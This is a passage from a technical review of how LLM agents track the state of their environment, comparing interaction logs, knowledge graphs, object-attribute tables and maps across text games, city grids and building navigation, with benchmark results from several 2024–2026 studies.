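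An oracle test, which gives the agent a correct state from the simulator, shows how much these errors mattered. With the true map in the prompt, both models scored about 95% in both the text and image versions, so most of their mistakes came from building a map rather than using one. In the text version, GPT-5.2 scored 72% after its own exploration, 90% from a complete log and about 95% from the true map, so it lost far more points through bad exploration than through misreading the log. Gemini 3 Pro lost five points in exploration and about eight in reading the log. In the image version, both models scored more than 30 points lower with the log than with the true map.

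Despite the oracle result, Zhang and colleagues found that both models did slightly worse when they wrote out a map before answering than when they answered directly. They infer that a model's internal picture is richer than the JSON it produces. One reason for the drop could be that "front-left and near" fits several cells, but a map with coordinates has to name one, and an error there can spoil every answer that depends on it. Potapov's maze agents did gain from writing notes before each move. Those notes described plans and explored areas in free text, which commits the model to much less than a table of coordinates does.

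Scenes with more accurate written maps still tended to have better answers, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 in text and 0.57 to 0.65 in images. In text, map accuracy therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in answer quality.

### When the objects move

A good state estimate also has to change when the world changes. Psychologists move an object while someone is away to test whether young children understand that the person can hold a false belief. Zhang and colleagues adapted this test by secretly moving or turning four objects after the agent had explored, then sending the agent back in with its full history to report what had changed.

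In the text version, both models identified about 98% of the changes and stopped almost as soon as they had seen the last one. They placed the moved objects with about 70% accuracy, slightly below the 75% they reached for all objects the first time. In the image version, GPT-5.2 identified 68% of the moves and 14% of the turns, and took about six unnecessary steps after seeing every change. Gemini 3 Pro identified 82.5% of the moves and 24% of the turns.

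To find out whether the remaining errors leaned towards the old positions, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure of belief inertia. For one object it is

$$s = \cos\theta \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are the positions the model reported before and after its second visit, and $\theta$ is the angle, measured at the true new position, between the directions to these two reports. The constant $\sigma$ is the typical error on objects that had not moved. Suppose a lamp moves six cells north, the model reports it only two cells north of the old spot, and $\sigma$ is 2. The error points straight back at the old position, so $\cos\theta = 1$ and $s = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. If the model had overshot by one cell, $s$ would be close to zero. Errors with no lean towards the past average out to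 about zero.

The average was 0.13 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Gemini 3 Pro in text, and 0.35 and 0.14 in images. For facing directions, the measure is the share of turned objects for which the model reported the same direction as before. In images this was 69% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 5.5% and 7.9% in text. Zhang and colleagues interpret the image results as a failure to overwrite old memories. But a model that cannot see which way a chair is facing is likely to repeat its earlier answer, and these two models mostly could not see facing directions in images. The text results are better evidence about memory, and they show only a slight bias towards the earlier state.

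### Longer logs

These errors arise even in short logs. Agents in the three-room scenes could explore for at most 20 steps before answering. An agent that fixes software or browses websites may accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read, and this length causes additional problems.

A language model processes its prompt using attention, which takes weighted averages over all the tokens so far. The weights add up to 1, so each extra token leaves less weight for the others. Suppose one relevant token gets 148 times the weight of an irrelevant one. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens it receives about 13% of the total weight, and among 100,000 about 0.15%. Real models lose less than this because they take many such averages in parallel and learn to sharpen them. Still, *MSA* (2026), which proposes a way to attend to only parts of a very large memory, attributes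 the decline of ordinary models on long inputs to the same kind of dilution.

Where information appears in the input also affects how well models use it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in between. In October 2026, *General Decision Models* tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three were still least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found a different bias across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a prompt contained conflicting evidence, the earlier evidence consistently had more influence. An agent should instead favor the later entry when its log records a mug on the table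 at step 3 and in the sink at step 40.

Models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose as texts get longer. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged each model's scores over two ranges, one up to 128,000 tokens and one up to a million, giving longer texts more weight. The average over the longer range was 24.3% lower for the typical model, but only 8.5% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% lower for the worst. Scores fell most on finding particular items in the text. In a test with eight linked items hidden in one text, GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.0 to 49.7, though both still scored about 98 over the longer range at learning a task from examples. Missing text may explain some of the drops, because the test harness cut out the middle of any text too long for a model's context window.

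Performance also drops on much shorter texts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost nothing. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mentioned.

The effect of a long context also depends on the kind of question. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) padded questions with irrelevant text. Accuracy held up fairly well on SQuAD, where a single passage contains the answer, but fell sharply on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several. Working out the state of the house from its log is more like HotpotQA, since the agent has to combine observations from several steps. A benchmark of single-fact questions will therefore tend to understate how much a long log hurts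 an agent.

### Knowing the better move and not making it

A model may also have the right information and still choose the wrong action. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for this inside three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. One environment is a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles, where the agent sees only the four cells next to it and has 24 steps to reach a goal. The other is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product matching a description.

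Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict how good each available action was. In the grid, an action's value depended on the length of the shortest route to the goal after that action, given the obstacles found so far. In the shop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product it might click and averaged the rewards. They then compared the probe's top-ranked action with the one the model chose.

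| Share of decisions (%) | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3 | 0.1–1.8 |
| WebShop | 39.8–43.9 | 8.3–12.7 |

In the grid, the probe picked the best move at least about 98% of the time, while the models picked it between 41% and 64% of the time. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 1,200 maps with the correct distances, and the models were not. But it also did well where the most direct route was blocked. The probe is only a weighted sum, which is too simple to find a route around obstacles by itself, so the activations must already have contained something close to the answer.

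A probe can read a value from the activations even if the model doesn't use it, so Luo and colleagues edited the activations to see whether the model's choices changed. Pushing the activations along the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect. They then compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and learned how the activations shift when the value of the moves changes. Edits along these directions changed the model's preferences more reliably, mostly in the later layers. When the probe chose the direction of the edit at each step, success on 100 new maps rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Average rewards in the shop also rose. The grid controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move according to the probe, which may account for part of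 the gain on the maps.

All three models are small and well behind the frontier, and stronger models may make better use of what they represent. The grid experiment also doesn't test raw history alone, because at every step the harness gave the agent an accurate list of the free cells and obstacles it had found so far and told it not to reconstruct the map from the dialogue. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B moved back and forth between the same actions in 81% of its episodes and reached the goal in 13%.

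## How is an explicit world model written, updated and searched?

In Park and colleagues' mazes, a program helped the weaker models by summarising the world. Its summaries were reliable because every observation came in a fixed format. Most text environments return prose. A harness that keeps a table or graph has to turn each reply into entries, keep them up to date and give the model the relevant ones.

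Suppose the agent in the three-room house keeps a knowledge graph. The graph consists of facts of the form (subject, relation, object), which researchers call triples. Each subject or object is a node, and each relation is an edge between two nodes. After step 5 the graph might include:

- (kitchen, is west of, hall)
- (bedroom, is east of, hall)
- (chest, is in, bedroom)
- (chest, state, locked)
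- (drawer, is in, kitchen)
- (drawer, state, open)
- (drawer, contains, brass key)
- (brass key, is in, drawer)

At step 6 the agent takes the key and the game replies "Taken." The table shows how that reply is added to the graph and then included in the next prompt.

| Step | In the house | Who usually does it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | "take key" and "Taken." become (key, is in, inventory) | Language model | It misses, garbles or invents a fact |
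| Match | "key" is the same thing as "brass key" | Code that compares names or embeddings | One object gets two entries |
| Resolve | The new fact conflicts with the two that put the key in the drawer | Language model or hand-written rules | It overlooks a conflict, or sees one where there is none |
| Delete | Both old facts go | Code | A true fact disappears, or half of a stale one stays |
| Retrieve | A search for "chest" finds its room, its lock and perhaps the key | Code with an embedding model | It leaves out a fact that matters |
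| Write | The harness pastes the retrieved facts into the prompt | Code | The model ignores or misreads them |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

A model that extracts facts from a game's reply may also need to see the action that prompted it. The reply "You take the brass key from the drawer" is enough by itself, but "Taken." doesn't name the object. The update step in *NeSyFS* takes both the action and the observation. The extraction prompt printed in *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) has a slot for the observation but none for the action, so it isn't sufficient for replies like "Taken."

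*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested each stage of several memory systems separately, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which stage failed. The tests used long simulated conversations, with about 15,000 labelled facts in each of two sets. The systems made and accumulated errors mostly while extracting and updating memories, and these errors then caused errors in later answers. In one example, a user has come to like parrots after disliking them, but the system stores the dislike. In another, a user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the system's record still has it improving to "Good". The error rates may not carry over to games, whose replies are shorter and more regular than these conversations about people's lives.

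### Deciding what is out of date

Before language models could do this on request, researchers relied on rules. Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021), in *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments*, trained Worldformer, a network that predicts how the knowledge graph of a text adventure will change after an action. Their data came from Jericho, a collection of published adventure games such as *Zork*. Worldformer lists only the facts to add, which average 3.4 per step, against 8.7 for the whole graph. Code then works out the deletions from three assumptions:

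- Places don't move relative to one another, so those facts stay.
- An object or character can be in only one place at a time.
- An object cannot have two opposite attributes, such as open and closed. A dictionary supplies the opposites.

In the house example, code that makes the second assumption would remove both facts about the key and the drawer, provided it treats "contains" as the inverse of "is in".

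Worldformer scored 39% on exact matches of whole facts in nine games that were not in its training data. A version that wrote out the entire next graph scored 29%. An older kind of graph builder, which combined grammar-based extraction tools with hand-written rules, scored 5%. Another older kind answered questions such as "What is my current location?" from the text. It matched 54% of individual words but scored 33% on exact matches, because it tended to copy more text than it needed. Worldformer was given the correct current graph, which an agent in the middle of a game would not have.

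AriGraph builds on this work but replaces both the trained network and the rules with prompts to a general language model. One prompt has the model extract triples. Code then collects every stored triple that shares an object with the new ones, and a second prompt has the model identify which of these the new ones replace. In one of the second prompt's examples, a player picks up a broom from the kitchen floor, so "broom, is in, inventory" replaces both "kitchen, contains, broom" and "broom, is on, floor".

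A language model can judge relations for which nobody wrote a rule, but it may judge the same case differently next time. The AriGraph prompt also repeatedly tells the model to keep a triple if in doubt, which makes outdated triples more likely to remain. Chen and colleagues warn that graphs are especially prone to inconsistent updates. In the house example, if the model removes (brass key, is in, drawer) but misses (drawer, contains, brass key), the graph puts the key in two places.

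### What each format keeps and loses

A graph is one of several formats, and each makes some questions easy to answer at the expense of others.

| Format | Entry for the house | Makes easy | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "I have the key. The chest is in the bedroom." | Recording anything, including plans and doubts | Code cannot reliably find or correct a single fact |
| Key-value state | Location: kitchen. Inventory: brass key | Overwriting, since each slot holds one current value | Anything without a slot |
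| Object-attribute table | Drawer: location kitchen, state open | Following one property while the others stay the same | Routes and other chains of relations |
| Knowledge graph | (brass key, is in, inventory) | Getting from one fact to related ones | Order, quantities and negative facts |
| Place graph | kitchen – hall – bedroom | Routes and untried exits, which code can compute | Distances, and everything that isn't a place |
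| Grid | Chest at row 2, column 9 | Distances, directions and obstacles | Vagueness, since every object needs an exact cell |

The formats overlap, since the triple (drawer, state, open) would fit equally well in an object-attribute table. *NeSyFS* stores relations and attributes as triples. It also stores past events this way, such as (agent, opened, drawer), which preserves a little of the history that a pure state estimate drops.

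Negative facts are hard to represent in a graph. Once the agent takes the key out of a drawer, no edge leads from the drawer to any contents, so the drawer looks much like one the agent never searched. *MemPlan* (2026) keeps a separate memory for negative facts. When the agent acts on an assumption that turns out to be false, it stores the assumption as an exclusion. The graph and the exclusions then go to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions by formal rules, and the planner cannot build on the failed assumption again. Enforcing the exclusions therefore does not depend on a language model noticing them in its prompt.

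In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four formats on the task of estimating, after each step, how close an agent is to its goal. They used 2,454 recorded episodes from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld, WebShop and BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle. The correct estimate rises evenly from 0 to 1 in an expert's episode and stays at 0 in an episode of random moves. They also added random steps to the ends of the expert episodes so that length alone wouldn't reveal the correct estimate.

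Their system, StateFactory, uses a language model to rewrite both the current state and the goal at every step as objects with attributes. An embedding model then scores how well the two agree:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{|\hat g_t|}\sum_{k \in \hat g_t}\max_{i \in \hat s_t}\big[\mathrm{sim}(d_k, d_i)\cdot \psi(k,i)\big]$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the set of objects in the goal, $\hat s_t$ is the set in the current state, and $d$ is an object's name. $\psi$ is the average similarity between the attribute values the goal requires and those the object has. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, and the similarity is 1 for a matching value and 0.2 for a wrong one. A cold mug on the table then scores 0.2, a hot mug on the table 0.6, and a hot mug in the cabinet 1.

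Shen and colleagues measured the error as $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between estimated and true progress. $D$ is 0 for a perfect estimate and about 0.71 for one uncorrelated with true progress.

| State format | Error |
|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.57 |
| Text description of the state | 0.43 |
| One description per object | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 |

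They attribute the order to what each format mixes together. In a long text, one important change barely alters the embedding of the whole. In "blue mug on the table", the colour interferes with the location. A naive baseline that assumes steadily rising progress had an error of 0.54, and the raw observations did worse than that.

The comparison is well controlled, but an embedding model read the states, and a language model may be much less affected by details such as a mug's colour. The extractor mattered about as much as the format. With object-attribute states, the error was 0.30 when gpt-oss-20b extracted them with reasoning and 0.55 when Qwen3-30B extracted them without it. A language model that judged progress from the episode, without a separate state, had an overall error of 0.32. Its error was lower than StateFactory's in TextWorld (0.12 against 0.20) and BlocksWorld (0.36 against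 0.43).

Shen and colleagues also used the scores to rank candidate actions for a ReAct agent. Success rose from 34% to 56% in ALFWorld, from 85% to 93% in BlocksWorld and from 23% to 35% in ScienceWorld. The baseline agent did not rank candidates, so some of the gain may come from considering several actions rather than from the format of the state.

### Searching a graph

A small graph could go into the prompt whole, but for a larger one the harness has to choose which parts to include. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) writes this step as $c_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t, h_t)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory and $c_t$ is what the model is given. It adds that memory influences an agent mainly through the prompt, so a correct fact that the search misses usually doesn't help the agent.

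AriGraph searches twice. The first search looks for triples. An embedding model finds the $w$ triples closest to a query, both ends of each triple become new queries, and the search repeats to a depth of $d$. In the house, a search for "chest" would go like this:

1. "Chest" leads to (chest, is in, bedroom) and (chest, state, locked).
2. "Bedroom" leads to (bedroom, is east of, hall).
3. "Hall" leads to (kitchen, is west of, hall).

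After three rounds the agent has its route, but the search may not have returned the fact that it is holding the key, because no chain of edges leads from the chest to the key. The search finds that fact only if the embedding model places "locked" near "key". This can happen because the search also returns triples about similar words. In an example from Anokhin and colleagues, a search for "grill" finds a fact about "grilling".

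The second search looks for episodes. AriGraph stores every observation in full and links it to the triples that came from it. If observation $i$ produced $N_i$ triples and the first search found $n_i$ of them, its relevance is

$$\frac{n_i}{N_i}\log_2 N_i$$

If the description of the bedroom produced four triples and the search found two of them, its relevance is 1. The observation "The chest is locked." produced only one triple, so its relevance is 0 whether or not the search found it. This makes sense because the full sentence adds nothing to the triple. The harness returns the few highest-scoring observations word for word, which can supply details that the extractor dropped.

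Anokhin and colleagues built an agent, Ariadne, on this memory. One model call updates a plan from the goal, recent observations, and the retrieved facts and episodes, and another chooses the action. Ordinary code uses the graph to list untried exits and compute routes, so the agent can choose "go to kitchen" instead of one direction at a time.

### AriGraph against other memories

Anokhin and colleagues tested Ariadne in three kinds of TextWorld game. In Treasure Hunt, each locker holds a key and a clue to the next. In Cooking, the agent must find and follow a recipe, and any mistake ends the game. In Cleaning, it must find 11 misplaced objects in nine rooms and put them back where they belong. For comparison, they kept the planning and acting parts and replaced the graph with other kinds of memory. All versions in the table used a GPT-4 model from January 2024. A score of 1 means a completed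 game.

| Memory | Treasure Hunt | Cooking | Cleaning | Prompt tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 14,000 by step 150 |
| Running summary | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 3,800 |
| Plain retrieval of past observations | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 4,000 |
| Retrieval weighted by recency and importance | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 7,500 |
| AriGraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 6,000 |
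| AriGraph without episodes | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 | – |
| Human players, average | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.59 | – |

Each agent's score is the average of its best three of five runs. This inflates every method's score, especially for methods whose results vary widely between runs. Even so, the margins are large. Ariadne also completed a Treasure Hunt with 36 rooms and seven keys.

Episodes helped in Cooking but hurt in Cleaning. The Cooking agent needs the exact wording of the recipe, which triples preserve poorly, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.64 without episodes. In Cleaning the objects move, so old observations give outdated locations, and the agent did better without episodes. Outdated observations may also explain why the full history did so badly at Cleaning.

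In *NetHack*, a dungeon game, an existing agent scored 675 on average when each observation described everything it had explored on the current level, and 342 when it saw only its current room. Ariadne, which also saw only its current room but had a graph, scored 593. Each setup was run only three times and the scores varied a good deal, but the graph seems to have recovered most of the information missing from the restricted view.

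These results come from old models. The full log was 14,000 tokens, far below the limit of GPT-4's context window, so the agent that failed with it had all the information it needed but could not use it. Newer models read logs of that length much better, as Peng's test suggested. The quality of the extractor also matters. With Llama-3-70B in place of GPT-4, AriGraph scored 0.47, 0.67 and 0.50 on the three games. Anokhin and colleagues did not check whether the graphs were correct, because synonyms and different ways of linking the same facts make a direct comparison hard. They measured how fast the graphs grew and found that growth slowed once the agent knew its surroundings.

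### Restating the state at every step

In *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024), the model writes its goal, current location, inventory and the places it has visited at each step, then a thought and an action, all in one call. Everything it writes stays in the prompt along with the observations, and the method uses no extractor, database or search. Outdated states remain in the prompt but don't need to be deleted, because the newest state always comes last.

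Rozanov and Rei checked the model's state tracking with a program for ALFWorld that updates the state whenever the environment accepts an action. If the agent goes to the fridge, for instance, the program sets its location to the fridge. The model's state matched the program's 88% of the time. Because ALFWorld is so regular, the program could have written the state instead of the model.

GPT-3.5 completed 77% of ALFWorld tasks with StateAct and 64% with ReAct, in which the model writes only thoughts and actions. It averaged 19 steps with StateAct and 31 with ReAct. To find out what caused the gain, Rozanov and Rei removed parts of the format. The table gives success rates averaged over five open models. The third environment, Textcraft, is a crafting game modelled on *Minecraft*.

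| What the model writes before acting (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop | Textcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought (ReAct) | 58 | 26 | 23 |
| State and thought | 58 | 18 | 34 |
| Goal and thought | 65 | 18 | 30 |
| Goal, state and thought (StateAct) | 66 | 28 | 31 |

In ALFWorld, the gain came from repeating the goal, which reminds the agent of its task but doesn't record the state of the world. Adding the state contributed almost nothing. Most of the gain came from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 10% to 46%, while the average of the other four rose only from 70% to 71%. In Textcraft, the state helped, by 11 points over ReAct. In WebShop, adding either the state or the goal alone to the thought made results worse, but adding both made them slightly better. Each model had one run on 100 tasks, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

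### Remembering which attempts paid off

AriGraph and StateAct both describe a game in progress, whereas GLoW carries knowledge over from one attempt to the next. Kim and Hwang designed GLoW for games where points are rare and the easy ones lead to dead ends. The 2025 version of their paper, *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, called it a world model, and the 2026 version, *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, calls it a world memory. "Memory" fits better, because GLoW mostly stores past attempts along with comments on them, and has no separate table of where things are.

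The global memory holds the five highest-scoring attempts in full and an archive of situations the agent has reached. A language model reads the five attempts and describes which areas the agent reached, where it got stuck and what looks promising. The model then picks a situation from the archive, weighing the score already achieved from there and what might lie beyond an obstacle. The harness returns to that situation by replaying the actions that led to it.

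The local memory covers three attempts of up to 50 steps each, all from the chosen situation. After each one, the model compares the attempts and notes two to four points where a choice made a difference. In *Zork*, a troll blocks the way beyond the cellar. Taking a sword beforehand earns no points, so an agent that learns only from points has no reason to take it. Comparing attempts with and without the sword shows its value. Kim and Hwang prove that, when estimating a choice's value, averaging over $m$ attempts divides the variance by $m$. The proof assumes independent attempts, but in GLoW each attempt draws on the previous one.

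The notes can be wrong. In the *Zork* analysis that Kim and Hwang print, the model wrote that placing an egg and a leaflet in a grating unlocked the cellar. The same analysis records that the agent went down through a trap door in the house, which is the real way in.

Kim and Hwang tested GLoW on ten Jericho games, with GPT-4.1 mini and a budget of 1,000 steps. Three comparisons are especially useful. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) keeps up to ten earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt as raw text. Intelligent Go-Explore (IGE), like GLoW, returns to archived situations, but it has no written analysis. XTX, the strongest earlier method, trains a network by trial and error over 800,000 steps. The table also shows KG-A2C, which trains in a similar way but uses a knowledge graph as its state.

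| Average score | Zork1 | Enchanter | Deephome | Ludicorp | Detective | Pentari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoW (1,000 steps) | 73.0 | 61.7 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 310.0 | 30.0 |
| IGE (1,000) | 44.3 | 50.0 | 71.3 | 28.3 | 316.7 | 30.0 |
| ICRL (1,000) | 51.7 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 233.3 | 26.7 |
| KG-A2C (1,600,000) | 40.2 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 338.0 | 44.0 |
| XTX (800,000) | 103.4 | 52.0 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 312.2 | 49.6 |

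GLoW was the best language-model method in seven of the ten games and came close to XTX in several, with a tiny fraction of XTX's steps. The model had probably not memorised the games, since without seeing any play it correctly answered only 11% of questions about routes in *Zork* and fewer than 20% for every game.

GLoW clearly outperforms putting raw attempts in the prompt in *Zork* and Ludicorp, but it is harder to say which part of GLoW is responsible. When Kim and Hwang removed the written analysis and chose situations from the stored attempts alone, the *Zork* score fell from 73 to 62. When they replaced the comparison of attempts with reflection on the latest one, it fell only to 70. Each figure averages three runs, and the scores of these reduced versions typically varied by about 14 points in *Zork* and by more than 20 in some other games. Removing everything at once clearly lowered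 the score only in some games, such as Ludicorp, where it dropped from 74 to 22.

The game also helped GLoW by listing the valid actions at every step and allowing it to replay a sequence exactly. GLoW depends on such replay, which would not be possible on a live website or in a real kitchen.

With the stronger GPT-4.1, GLoW beat XTX in five of six games and every earlier method in four. Kim and Hwang report in their conference slides that in *Zork* it still returns too often to safe, early situations instead of deeper ones whose value is uncertain. In *Deephome*, they report, it solves a puzzle that opens up others and then goes back to exploring familiar rooms. They attribute both failures to the model, which estimates value well a few steps ahead but loses track of longer chains of cause and effect.

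## Do maps beat the interaction log?

In AriGraph's text games, a knowledge graph beat the full log by a wide margin, but every agent in that comparison ran on a GPT-4 model from January 2024. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on newer models in *Thinking on Maps*. They kept the exploration fixed and asked every model the same questions afterwards, so the scores depend mainly on how well a model can use each kind of memory.

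### Fifteen cities and four kinds of memory

Wei and colleagues took small areas of 15 cities from OpenStreetMap, a free map database, and turned each into a 20-by-20 grid of cells. A cell can hold a road, an intersection or a place such as a café, and each grid has 9 to 21 places. The agent sees only the five-by-five block of cells around it.

A script, not the model, picks the nearest place in view that the agent has not yet visited, and the agent takes the shortest road there. Exploration ends when the agent has visited every place. Poor exploration, which lowered GPT-5.2's score so much in Zhang and colleagues' rooms, therefore has little effect on scores here. Replacing the script with either of two others, one of which picked places at random, changed GPT-5.2's total score by at most two points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less than one.

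The model then answers 24 multiple-choice questions about each city, 360 in all. Eight per city are about the direction from one place to another. Four each are about distances, the closest of several places, the region with the most or fewest places, and the shortest of several routes. Guessing would score about 25%.

Wei and colleagues compared four memories:

- The dialogue is the raw log of observations and actions, as it builds up in the conversation.
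- The node sequence lists the places and intersections in the order the agent reached them, with what it could see at each one and the routes it took. The agent doesn't add anything that is already on the list.
- The graph records which places and intersections have a road between them.
- The map adds an estimated position for each place and the shape of the roads.

| Accuracy (%) | Total | Direction | Distance | Closest place | Density | Shortest route |
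|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, dialogue | 43.9 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 51.7 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2, node sequence | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2, graph | 49.4 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2, map | 59.2 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 61.7 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, dialogue | 79.4 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, node sequence | 86.1 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 88.3 | 61.7 | 91.7 |
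| Gemini 2.5 Pro, graph | 76.7 | 90.0 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 45.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, map | 72.2 | 84.2 | 51.7 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 93.3 |

The node sequence had the highest total for all five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini, Claude 4.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2), averaging 72%, against 60% for the map, 59% for the dialogue and 55% for the graph. It is still a log, but tidier and about half the size of the dialogue. The graph and the map are much smaller, at 13% and 18% of the dialogue's size for GPT-5.2. They raised GPT-5.2's total and lowered Gemini's. Gemini already handled the dialogue well, so a compact format had less room to help, and the information it left out could hurt more.

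The best format depended on the question. All three structured memories raised GPT-5.2's score on shortest routes from 50% to above 90%, but the graph lowered its score on directions from 53.3% to 31.7%, not far above guessing. The drop makes sense because the graph lists connections without recording which way the roads run. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 25% on directions with the graph, but it did far better on routes with the graph (88%) than with the node sequence (58%).

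Gemini's 90% score on directions from the graph alone is therefore odd. The places are real (one question was about the route between Café Le Dôme and Café de l'Alma in Paris), so Gemini may already have known where some of them are. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using random names in their tasks.

The structured memories may also contain distances that the dialogue never spelled out, which would give them an advantage unrelated to their format. GPT-5.2 scored below chance on distances when it had only the dialogue. In one trace that Wei and colleagues examined, a Claude model working from the dialogue reported having no concrete distances, but with the graph it cited about 75 metres. However, Gemini scored 95% on distances from the dialogue.

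### Keeping the log as well

Wei and colleagues also tested each structured memory together with the dialogue.

| Total accuracy (%) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue alone | 43.9 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 61.1 | 43.6 |
| Node sequence and dialogue | 77.5 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| Graph and dialogue | 61.1 | 80.6 | 68.3 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
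| Map and dialogue | 60.6 | 77.2 | 68.6 | 61.1 | 63.9 |

The dialogue made up for much of what the graph had lost. GPT-5.2's score on directions returned to 53.3%, the same as with the dialogue alone, and the model kept most of its gain on routes.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a structured memory plus the dialogue consistently beats the dialogue alone, but their results include exceptions. Qwen3 did worse with the graph added, and Gemini did worse with the map added. Gemini's loss came mostly from distances, where it scored 95% with the dialogue alone and 63% with both. The map seems to have made Gemini rely less on dialogue it could already interpret well. Adding a map can therefore hurt performance even when the full dialogue stays in the prompt.

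Every model in these comparisons answered directly, with no instruction to reason first. Wei and colleagues tested other prompts only with the node sequence. A prompt that made the model draw up a plan and then choose among several answers raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 56% to 74% and GPT-5.2's from 78% to 81%. The same prompt might close some of the gap for models given the raw dialogue. In the first table, each score outside the total and directions columns is based on only 60 questions, so differences of a few points there may be due to chance.

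### Following directions through a building

Vision-and-language navigation comes closer to testing whether a map helps an agent choose its next move, which a quiz after exploration does not show. The agent starts in a 3D scan of a real building and gets an instruction such as "Exit the room, pass the white table, stop in the bedroom". It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the target.

*One Agent to Guide Them All* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GTA, an agent built around an explicit map. Its harness assembles a 3D model of the surroundings from a depth camera and the agent's exact position, and keeps a graph of the places the agent has visited and how often. At each decision, GPT-5.1 receives a bird's-eye picture of the 3D model, up to four earlier photographs facing different directions, a checklist of the instruction's parts and a log of up to 20 recent moves. It then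 picks a point in one of the photographs, and code computes that point's location in the building.

GTA succeeded in 48.8% of 1,839 episodes. The best earlier agent with no training on the task reached 41.0%, though with a different language model, and the best agent trained for the task reached 64.2%. Li and colleagues also compared GTA with an earlier method, STRIDER, using GPT-5.1 for both on the same 100 episodes. GTA scored 47% and STRIDER 40%. STRIDER had scored 35% with its original model, so the newer model added 5 points and the switch to GTA added another 7.

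They also added their map to other agents and report that every one improved, in both simplified and realistic buildings. The gains were largest when the instruction named a goal, such as a pillow in the bedroom, but gave no directions for reaching it.

On the 100 episodes, removing only the photographs from GTA lowered success by 16 points, removing only the bird's-eye picture lowered it by 5, and removing only the graph of visited spots lowered it by 3. Five points is five episodes, so the effect of the picture could be chance. Either way, the agent relied much more on the photographs than on the bird's-eye picture.

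How the agent recovered from mistakes mattered more than the picture did:

| GTA's way of recovering from a wrong turn | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never turns back | 31 |
| Goes back to the last junction when the harness detects a loop | 37 |
| Also remembers which branches have failed there | 39 |
| Also checks whether each branch looks as the model expected | 47 |

The version of GTA that never turned back scored below STRIDER, which suggests that GTA's advantage came from recovery as much as from the map. The graph of visited spots still contributed, because the harness used it to detect loops and retrace the agent's steps.

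### The same map, unused

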